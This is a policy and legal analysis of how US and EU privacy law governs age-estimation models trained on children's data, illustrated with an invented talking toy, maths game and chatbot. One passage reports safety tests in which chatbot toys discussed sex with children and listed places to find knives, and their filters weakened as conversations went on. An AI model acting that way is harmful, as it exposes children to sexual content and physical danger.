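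The FTC allows companies to keep children's data for a reasonable fixed period, but it rejected some commenters' requests to keep it indefinitely for purposes such as making sure that a service suits its users' ages. This makes it harder to track a model's accuracy over time, because a company can keep last year's error rates but eventually has to delete the recordings behind them. Once they are deleted, if recall falls from 80% to 75% on a new group of children, the company can't test the new model on the old group to find out whether the model or the children changed.

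An operator needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies", because the FTC said in its 2025 commentary that such disclosures are not integral to a service. The parent must be able to refuse and still let the child play.

A vendor that only supports the game's internal operations is not a third party under the rule. But if it also uses the children's recordings to train a model it sells to other customers, it is using them for its own purposes, and the game company probably needs the separate consent.

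### Training on data from an age check

The 2026 enforcement statement protects operators that collect information without parental consent to determine "a user's age", provided they use it for nothing else. A company could argue that training serves this purpose, since an untrained model can't determine anyone's age. The statement also requires operators to take reasonable steps to establish that a method is likely to be accurate, which they can hardly do without testing it.

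The argument is weak for training. "A user's age" most naturally means the age of the person being checked, but training uses one child's data to estimate other people's ages. Training data also has to be kept after the check, whereas the statement requires prompt deletion. Cooley is probably right that the statement doesn't cover training. The restriction also applies to adults' information, so a company that trained on adults' face scans from the same check could lose the protection too.

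Testing is easier to justify than training. When a player completes a face scan, the company could compare the result with the player's behavioural score, add one to a count of correct or incorrect estimates, and delete the scan. The company would keep an error rate but no record of the child. The statement doesn't expressly permit this, but an operator seems to have no other way to check accuracy on its own users.

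### Orders to delete trained models

A company that trains a model on children's data without the necessary consent may have to delete the model as well as the data. In March 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled with the FTC and the Justice Department over data from children as young as eight. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the models and algorithms they had developed from the data. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes this as the first COPPA case to require such deletion. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that it could become a standard penalty even where algorithms aren't the main issue.

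In 2023 the FTC obtained a similar order against Edmodo, an online classroom platform that had used pupils' data for advertising. Edmodo had kept their data indefinitely until at least 2020. The order requires a retention schedule, and according to the FTC's business guidance, the retention period may not exceed one year.

The 2023 order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with children's information that the company collected without consent from a parent or authorisation from a school. Read literally, the order could cover a model trained on millions of accounts because of a few such records.

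The FTC's case against Amazon in the same year shows that the agency doesn't always require a company to delete its models. Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely, and the government alleged that it used unlawfully retained data to improve its Alexa voice assistant. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* quotes Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya's warning that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law". Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The order prohibits it from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve products, but the terms the FTC announced don't include deleting existing models.

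These were settlements, so they bind only the companies involved, and none concerned an age model. But the game company could get into similar trouble. Suppose that, before it had any reason to doubt her age, it trained a model on touch data from the girl who registered as 18. Once the company knows she is nine, it can't use the copy of that data in the training set again without her parent's consent. Deleting her account isn't enough, and the company needs a record of whose data went into each version of the model.

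### Reusing data for training under the GDPR

Running a game and training an age model are different purposes, so the company normally has to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. It must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards it applies.

The company can plausibly argue that training on coded swipe records is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, because training has little direct effect on the child who supplied them and the company can remove her name first. The argument is weak for private messages, because children wouldn't expect this use and a message can reveal almost anything. If the company had no lawful basis for holding the nine-year-old's data, arguing that the purposes are compatible won't supply one.

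The GDPR gives research more leeway. Article 5 treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose and allows longer storage, if the researchers apply safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Under a recital, research includes technological development and privately funded work. A game company might try to rely on this, but ordinary product development doesn't qualify just because the company calls it research. Its claim would be more convincing if it published its methods and results. The company needs a lawful basis whether or not the work counts as research.

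Article 5 treats statistics the same way. According to another recital, the result must be aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. Measuring a model's error rate fits this description fairly well, but training a model that will be used to decide how to treat individual players doesn't.

### Does the trained model contain personal data?

The European Data Protection Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract from the model personal data about people in the training set, or obtain that data through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used.

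How much an age model can reveal about the children in its training data depends on its design. A small formula that gives a weight to each of 22 swipe features probably retains very little about any one child. Some classifiers, however, store training examples and compare new users with them. A language model trained on children's chats may have memorised a name or a school. Even without extracting any data, an attacker who already has a child's swipes might notice that the model is unusually confident about them, which suggests that she was in the training data.

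The opinion then considers what happens if the training was unlawful:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators assess the effect case by case. A company relying on legitimate interests has to count the unlawful training against itself.
- If another company uses such a model, it should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. A game company that buys an age model therefore can't simply trust the vendor.
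- If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't make its later use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to the new players whose data the company feeds into it.

The third outcome could let a company break the law during training and keep the benefit. The Board partly answers this by noting that regulators can still act against the original processing. They can impose a fine or order the company to erase some or all of the training data or, if proportionate, the model itself. They can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The FTC's Kurbo and Edmodo orders are simpler, since they cover a model because of the data used to develop it, even if no one could extract that data from it.

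The Board also suggests waiting a while between collecting training data and using them, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. Both measures would help parents who discover their child's account late.

### One dataset collected with parents' consent

ChildCIdb, the Madrid dataset used for the classifier that sorted young children into age bands, is an example of careful data collection. The researchers recruited children through a single school, GSD Las Suertes. They met parents there, let them try the games, answered their questions, and emailed them an information sheet about the project's aims and privacy. Parents then agreed in writing to their child taking part and to the researchers sharing the data with other researchers. The team also presents its progress to families every year.

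Parents supplied each child's date of birth, so the age labels are highly reliable. They also supplied school grades and reported whether the child was born prematurely, had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or had used a mobile device before. The ADHD information is health data, a special category under the GDPR.

Only 18 of the 438 children in the dataset's first release were under two. *Longitudinal Analysis and Quantitative Assessment of Child Development through Mobile Interaction* (Ruiz-Garcia, Tolosana and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team had held six sessions with 615 children by October 2022. The dataset has since grown to more than 940 children.

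To get the first release, a researcher signs a licence agreement and emails the university team with contact details and the purpose of the work. The team then sends a username, a password and a time slot for the download, according to BiDA Lab's *ChildCIdb_v1*. Other datasets are easier to get. Vatavu's *Children Touch Input Dataset* offers touch data from 89 children aged 3 to 6 as a free download for research, under a licence.

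Under the stricter procedure, the Madrid team knows who has copies, which matters if a family changes its mind. A child who was eight at the first session in January 2020 is now about 14 and might well have her own view. The team can delete her records from its server, but it has to rely on other laboratories to delete their copies.

The dataset's main limitation for the game company is that it stops at age 8, well short of 13. Jimenez-Oviedo and colleagues also call for a larger sample from different cultures and social backgrounds. Parents who agreed to research on child development haven't obviously agreed to help build a commercial age check.

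### Proving accuracy with less data

Regulators want evidence that age models work on children under 13. Companies need data from these children to produce it, but regulators also want them to limit how much they collect.

A company can avoid part of the problem by training on synthetic data, such as artificial swipes or conversations, which it can generate in any quantity. But the generator has to learn how children behave, usually from data about real children. A good score on synthetic data, such as the artificial dialogues that Zhang and colleagues used, shows only that the model agrees with the generator, so it can't establish the model's error rate on real children.

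In federated training, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which a server combines. The raw touch data stays on the device, but the changes can sometimes reveal training data. Federated training also doesn't make the age labels more accurate, because the device has only the age that someone entered. A device can test the model locally and report a count of errors, but if a nine-year-old is registered as 18, the device will count a correct answer of "child" as an error.

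A small test set with parental consent gives much better evidence, and it can be smaller than one might expect. To measure a model's recall $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, a company needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

children. For a margin of five percentage points, that is about 250 children if the recall is 80% and about 385 if it is 50%. Testing 11-, 12-, 13- and 14-year-olds separately would take at most about 1,540 participants, not vastly more than the Madrid school project has reached. The company would need more to check disabled children or second-language speakers separately. It can measure errors on adults without using any children's data.

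A test set that requires parental consent leaves out the children a general-audience service most needs to find. These children signed up without telling their parents, who can't consent to a study of an account they don't know about. A company could ask parents after the model has flagged their children, but if the test set contained only flagged children, the model's measured recall would be 100%. The test set also needs children the model missed, whom the company might learn about from parents' complaints or later face scans.

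An independent laboratory could hold one test set of children's data, collected with consent, and run many companies' models on it, so that each company wouldn't have to recruit children itself. This would work for voice recordings and perhaps for swipes on common devices, but not for a model that depends on a player's friends and months of activity in one game, because only the company being tested has those records.

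## Age-group detection in AI toys, learning apps and chatbots

A company could use the same age model in a toy, a learning game and a chatbot, and have different legal duties to the same child in each. This section uses three invented products, all similar to ones already on sale, to explain why.

### A talking toy for ages 5 to 8

Suppose a company sells a plush bear for children aged 5 to 8. When a child squeezes its paw and asks a question, the bear sends the recording over the home wifi to a language model and plays the answer as speech. Another model estimates from the child's voice and choice of words whether she is 5–6 or 7–8, so that the bear can adjust its language. To explain why the moon changes shape, the bear talks about a ball and a torch with a five-year-old, but might use the word "orbit" with an eight-year-old.

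| Step | COPPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Recordings and a device number, with the transcripts and session times stored under it | The same data, and the age band |
| Permission needed | A parent's verifiable consent before the first recording | A lawful basis and an impact assessment; a parent's authorisation if the basis is consent |
| Result | "7–8" | "7–8", which is personal data |
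| Duties triggered | None, because they all applied from the start | Explain the estimate and correct it if it is wrong |
| What to store | The consent record and the current band | The same, with a date on the band |
| What to delete | Recordings after each answer, transcripts on a published schedule, everything if a parent asks | The same, and old bands |

The bear is primarily for children, so the estimate has no effect on the company's duties under COPPA. In practice the bear should stay silent until a parent has set it up in a phone app and agreed to a notice that mentions the age estimate. The company can't skip this step by relying on COPPA's voice exception, which doesn't allow it to estimate age from a recording. Nor can it rely on the FTC's 2026 enforcement statement, which excludes services like this one. Davis Polk reports that an adviser to the FTC's chairman called the statement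 a "very narrow carveout".

If a parent is holding the phone, the company can simply ask how old the child is. Analysing the child's voice to infer her age would then be hard to defend under the GDPR.

Inference has one advantage, which is that it can respond to whoever is talking. Suppose a girl and her older brother share the bear and belong in different age bands. If their mother entered the girl's age and the girl does 90% of the talking, the entered age is right 90% of the time. A model would have to be more than 90% accurate to do better. That is ambitious for short bursts of speech, since language models did badly on six-second clips even when Stewart and colleagues asked them only whether a child was over 13.

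A better design might ignore age and respond to the child's language. A toy bear can answer short, simple sentences with short, simple sentences without estimating the child's age. This would also suit an eight-year-old who has a speech delay or is new to English.

Visiting friends pose a harder problem than siblings. The parent who set up the bear can't consent for someone else's child, and the bear can't detect a visitor without comparing voiceprints, which would mean collecting more sensitive data about the whole household. COPPA's voice exception might cover the visitor if the bear only answered her questions, but not if it also estimated her age.

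### Apitor, and toys that shops no longer sell

A toy maker can face more legal trouble from its suppliers than from the model it uses to estimate children's ages. In September 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robots for ages 6 to 14. Apitor's Android app required users to share their location to connect the robot. According to the complaint, the app contained JPush, another company's software, which sent children's precise location to JPush's servers without their parents' knowledge. JPush's developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising.

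The proposed order required Apitor to delete the data unless it told parents and got their consent, and to make sure any outside software it uses complies with COPPA. It also set a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor couldn't pay.

The case was about location, but a conversational toy depends on outside suppliers even more than a robot does. The bear's maker might buy speech recognition from one company, the language model from another and usage statistics from a third. The FTC pointed out in its advice to businesses after the settlement that Apitor claimed COPPA compliance in its privacy policy, while its supplier's policy mentioned location tracking. The bear's maker should therefore check its suppliers' terms for any right to keep recordings or train on them, since disclosing recordings for training would need a parent's separate consent.

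Apitor appears to be the COPPA case closest to involving an AI toy so far. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes the FTC's recent enforcement as "somewhat routine". Shops and state legislators have acted faster than the FTC, mainly in response to what AI toys say.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 safety report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a stuffed panda and a toy bunny, discussed sex explicitly and explained where to find household hazards. The panda listed ten places to find knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling two of the tested toys, according to Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). LAist's *Amazon unlists most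 AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amazon had removed most AI chatbot toys from its listings by 4 December.

California went further in September and banned the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. The ban runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

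The bear very likely fits this definition if it remembers the child from one day to the next. If it forgets her after every session, the maker could argue that it doesn't sustain a relationship. This might not be enough, because a plush animal that chats with a lonely six-year-old may meet her social needs even without memory. The law exempts some voice-controlled speakers, but not those likely to elicit emotional responses, and toy bears are made largely to elicit such responses.

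### A learning game that adapts to skill

Suppose most players of a company's maths game are teenagers and adults, but its cartoon characters and easy levels also make it partly a children's game. This makes it a mixed-audience service under COPPA. The game asks every new player for a birth date on a neutral form, then records answers, timing and mistakes to choose the next problem. One player says she is 15.

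| Step | COPPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Almost nothing before the age question; then answers, timing and mistakes | Answers, timing and mistakes |
| Permission needed | None for a player who says she is 15; a parent's consent for one who says she is 10, unless an exception applies | A lawful basis for adapting the difficulty, and a fresh assessment before using the results to infer age |
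| Result | "Level 7 of 40" | "Level 7 of 40", which is personal data |
| Duties triggered | None, unless the company treats the level as an age | Explain the adaptation; stricter duties if the level suggests a child |
| What to store | The current level | The current level |
| What to delete | Individual answers once they stop helping to set the difficulty | The same |

A game company can end up with most of an age model without intending to build one, because a player's skill level can easily become evidence of age. Suppose 10% of players who claim to be 13 or older are actually younger. If 30% of those children are at level 7, compared with 3% of the older players, about 53% of everyone at level 7 is under 13. The company may also notice that some players are online only between the end of the school day and 8 p.m. If that pattern is three times as common among the under-13s, and unrelated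 to skill, about 77% of level-7 players who show it are under 13.

That probably doesn't give the company actual knowledge if it uses the level only to choose problems. But actual knowledge becomes much harder to deny once the company treats skill as age, for example if it renames level 7 "third grade" and sells advertisers access to "eight- and nine-year-olds", or if its software turns off chat for everyone below level 10 because they seem to be children.

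Keeping neutral level names is therefore sensible, but the level number still reveals just as much about a child's age. A neutral name protects the company only if its other systems don't use the level as a stand-in for age. An engineer who adds "current level" to an advertising model to improve the click rate could remove that protection without ever mentioning children.

Under the GDPR, the company has a good argument that it needs to process a player's answers, because adapting the difficulty is what this game offers. Inferring the player's age from those answers would be a new purpose. The company also must not ignore what it learns about her age. If her record strongly suggests that she is eight, the balance of interests changes even if the company never records her age.

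The main reason to keep skill out of an age model is that the errors would fall on people with learning disabilities. A 15-year-old with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic, may spend months on the same problems as an eight-year-old. A model that relied on skill would probably classify her as a child. A company that leaves skill out will miss some children, because skill is probably one of its better signals. I think that is acceptable, since the game can use a player's declared age, other signals or a parent's report instead.

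If the company concludes that the player is under 13, it could let her keep solving problems in a version without chat or advertising while it tries to reach a parent. That version might store only a device number and her level, though it is arguable whether the internal-operations exception covers the level.

### When a school chooses the game

If a third-grade teacher sets up the game for her class, the company doesn't need to infer the pupils' ages, because the school can supply a grade or an age band. Under the FTC's reasoning, information from a source other than the child isn't collected from the child. But the company then knows it has a class of eight-year-olds, even if most of its other players are adults.

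FTC staff guidance lets a school consent in the parents' place if the company uses pupils' information for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose. A classroom maths game may record answers to choose the next problem or to show the teacher which pupils are struggling with fractions. The company may not use those records for advertising, or to train an age-estimation model for the game's home version, unless parents agree.

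The FTC did not include a formal school exception in the 2025 amendments, so the distinction between improving a lesson and improving a product still depends on that guidance. A cautious company would read "for the school's benefit" narrowly, especially after the order that required Edmodo to delete models built on pupils' data.

The risk may be greatest after school. If a pupil uses her school account at home in the ordinary version of the game, the school's consent doesn't cover that use. The company should keep the school and ordinary versions separate, and ask a parent before linking them.

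Under the GDPR, the school is usually the controller because it decides why and how to process pupils' data. The company is then a processor that acts on the school's instructions. A state school can often rely on its public task as the lawful basis, in which case the age of digital consent doesn't matter. If the company uses pupils' answers to build its own age model, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own lawful basis, which a contract with the school wouldn't provide by itself.

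### How many children under 13 use chatbots

Surveys have found that a substantial minority of younger children use chatbots, but the estimates vary. In a 2025 survey by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, 22% of children aged 8 to 12 said they used generative AI tools, most often ChatGPT. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in the same year that 8% of parents of a child aged 12 or under said their child used AI chatbots. The American figure is lower partly because it includes toddlers, and it counts only use that parents know about.

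Figures for wider age groups are higher. Turner, on the technology news site DIGIT, reports Ofcom's finding that half of online 8- to 17-year-olds say they use AI tools. The 17-year-olds presumably account for much of that. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives 2026 Summary Report* (2026), an interview study, found that most of the children it followed used AI, many of them ChatGPT or Gemini. The sample was too small to give percentages, but the finding suggests that AI use has become ordinary.

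If the service requires users to be at least 13, few of these children could have joined honestly. Many children are still not asked for proof of age. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 51% of 8- to 17-year-olds on popular services have been asked for it, up from 41% before the UK's child safety duties began. Only 5% said they had bypassed an age gate, compared with 32% in the Internet Matters survey. The two surveys probably used different definitions of bypassing.

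### A chatbot that finds a ten-year-old

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot accepts users aged 13 and over. A boy registers as 14 and uses it for three weeks. He asks for help with fifth-grade fractions, mentions that his mum takes the tablet away at eight o'clock, and asks what to do about a friend who has stopped talking to him. The chatbot has a model that detects users under 13, whereas most companies' systems detect users under 18. The model gives a 90% probability that he is under 13, and its best estimate of his age is ten.

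| Step | COPPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Messages, account details and times of use | The same |
| Permission needed | None until the company knows he is a child | A lawful basis from the first message, which the company probably lacks if its terms exclude him |
| Result | "Under 13, probably 10" | The same |
| Duties triggered | A parent's consent, or deletion, if the estimate counts as knowledge | Stop the processing, erase unlawfully processed data and tell recipients |
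| What to store | A record that the company acted, and when | The least it needs to stop him registering again |
| What to delete | Conversations, the age estimate and copies in training sets | The same |

The company shouldn't delete everything immediately. If its probabilities are well calibrated, 100 of every 1,000 users with the boy's score are 13 or older, and immediate deletion would destroy their conversations unnecessarily. It can first lock the account, stop all other uses of the data and offer a face scan. The FTC's 2026 statement would let it do this without contacting a parent, if it meets the statement's conditions. COPPA sets no deadline for the check, but a fixed deadline of perhaps two weeks would prevent the company from using the lock to keep a child's data indefinitely.

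If the company trains its language model on conversations, his messages may already be in a training set after three weeks. The Kurbo and Edmodo orders show that a company can also lose a model built on unlawfully collected data. The company could avoid much of this risk by keeping every new account's conversations out of training until its age model has had time to produce a result. It would wait longer for new data, but users would lose nothing.

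The boy's score might also cross the threshold and lock him out while he is telling the chatbot that he wants to hurt himself. A California law that the governor signed on 10 September requires chatbot operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and it also imposes time limits for minors and requires built-in mental health resources (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). But if the boy registered by himself, he has probably not linked a parent's account, so the operator may have no parent to alert. The chatbot should at least give him a crisis line before it locks him out, and the company should keep the part of the conversation it needs to deal with the emergency.

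Data that a company doesn't delete may end up with someone else. When the chatbot company Character.AI went into bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they wanted any sale of the business to protect users' data, including children's private conversations. They also warned that a buyer could reverse the limits that Character.AI had voluntarily placed on minors' access. A company's privacy promises may not outlast it, which is a good practical reason to delete children's chats early.

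### What regulators have done about chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they limit use by children, how they enforce their age restrictions, and how they use or share what people tell the chatbots. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They do show that the FTC looks beyond whether a company has a stated age limit.

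On 14 October 2026, attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, their core claim is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while allowing harm to minors. Arizona alleges that offering the product without adequate age verification was unfair. Montana alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise location without consent, and Arkansas relies on its own children's privacy statute. On the same day, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

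None of these is a COPPA judgment, and the states' claims are still allegations. The claims matter because they rest mostly on consumer protection law, so a chatbot company that avoided actual knowledge under COPPA by never checking whether its users were children could still have to defend that choice against a claim that it was an unfair practice.

Cognosphere, a game developer, is the more relevant precedent for companies that do estimate users' ages. Davis Polk says it agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million over allegations that included failing to act after it learned that specific users were children. Ignoring a score that indicates a user is a child would look much like that failure.

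TikTok's $400 million COPPA settlement may be less final than it seemed in August. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have vacated an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC. This appears to be the same settlement.

### What each design choice removes and costs

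Companies can avoid some of these problems by changing the product instead of improving the age model.

| Choice | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safe settings for all | The need to know a user's age before choosing settings | Parental consent under COPPA wherever the company knows, or must assume, that a user is a child | Adults lose features, and the company loses advertising revenue |
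| Inference on the device | Most of the raw data on the company's servers | The result, if the device sends it; ePrivacy rules in Europe | Smaller models that are harder to test |
| Coarse age bands | Unnecessary detail about each child | Any duty that depends on an age inside a band | The company can't always tell which rule applies |
| Session-only scores | A long-lived profile and stale ages | The need for permission to collect the data during the session | Every session starts with no evidence |
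| A parent-set age | Age inference itself | The need to check that an adult set it | Wrong when siblings share, or when the parent lies |
| A signal from an app store or operating system | The need to collect age data from the child | The duties that follow from knowing her age | The company inherits someone else's mistakes |

The last choice has the sharpest trade-off. It largely solves the problem of gathering data before a parent agrees, because the signal doesn't come from the child, but it also makes it nearly impossible for a company to claim it didn't know the child's age. In California, an app developer that receives an age signal has actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That knowledge applies across all versions of the app, so if the chatbot's tablet app receives an under-13 signal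 for the boy, the company can't treat him as 14 on its website.

Such a signal is accurate only if the information behind it is accurate. Many children use a device that an adult set up, and they start young. Ofcom (2026) found that 65% of parents of children aged between six months and two years say their child goes online. If a mother gives her old tablet to her son without changing the account, the signal will identify him as an adult. A chatbot company that relied only on this signal would estimate his age less accurately than one that considered his question about fifth-grade fractions.

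Coarse age bands work well when they match the decision they are used for. The toy bear needs two bands at most. A chatbot's "under 18" band suits its content rules but doesn't separate out children under 13, whom COPPA covers. Adding an under-13 band would fix that, but could also leave the company with COPPA duties towards thousands of children.

Session-only scores suit the bear and the game better than the chatbot. If the bear misjudges a child's age for the first two minutes, she hears a few words she doesn't know. A chatbot that discarded its age estimate after each session would start every session by treating the ten-year-old as a 14-year-old, and might never collect enough evidence in one session to correct the estimate.

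Developers can also combine these choices. For the bear, I would start with an age set by the parent and adjust the language within each session without storing a score. The learning game could use neutral skill levels and apply child-safe settings to everyone under 18. The chatbot has no similarly easy solution, because it has to treat adults as adults and still deal with children who use it when they aren't supposed to.

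### Bans, age checks or safeguards for everyone

Experts disagree about whether better age detection is worth pursuing. One answer is California's toy ban, which is meant to keep AI toys away from children until somebody shows how to make them safe. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, cites data privacy among the risks, along with sexual content and addictive features. The ban's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, said the pause would give the state time to get safety standards right.

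The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, replied in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that a temporary ban only postpones the problem. It also warned that an earlier draft, which covered products for under-18s, could ban tutoring tools that use play. The final law reduces that risk because it covers only physical products for under-16s. It doesn't apply to the maths game as an app, but it might apply to a talking robot that teaches the same fractions.

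In their complaints, the eight states suing OpenAI lean towards stronger age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, by contrast, argued in its 2023 paper *Privacy First* for strong privacy protections for people of all ages in place of laws aimed at particular groups. A company barred from building advertising profiles of anyone doesn't need to find out which of its users are children.

California's new social media law shows how the two approaches can overlap. Lecher explains that it requires companies either to stop offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, or to keep those users out. A company could remove infinite scroll for everybody and ask nobody's age, but otherwise it seems to need to know who is under 16. The Electronic Frontier Foundation still opposed the law, because it thinks the definition of addictive features is so broad that the law would in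 effect ban under-16s from social media.

The toy tests are good evidence for putting safeguards before age detection. The makers of the panda and the bunny already knew that children would use the toys, which still talked about sex and knives. Accurate age detection would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the toys' answers. The same is probably true of a fair number of failures in products made only for children.

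The argument is weaker for a general chatbot. Some safeguards, such as not training on private conversations or not pretending to have feelings, could reasonably apply to everyone. Others would take away things adults legitimately want, such as help with a violent novel or frank advice about sex. Even if the company applied every child setting to every user, it couldn't keep the ten-year-old's account without a parent's consent once it knew his age.
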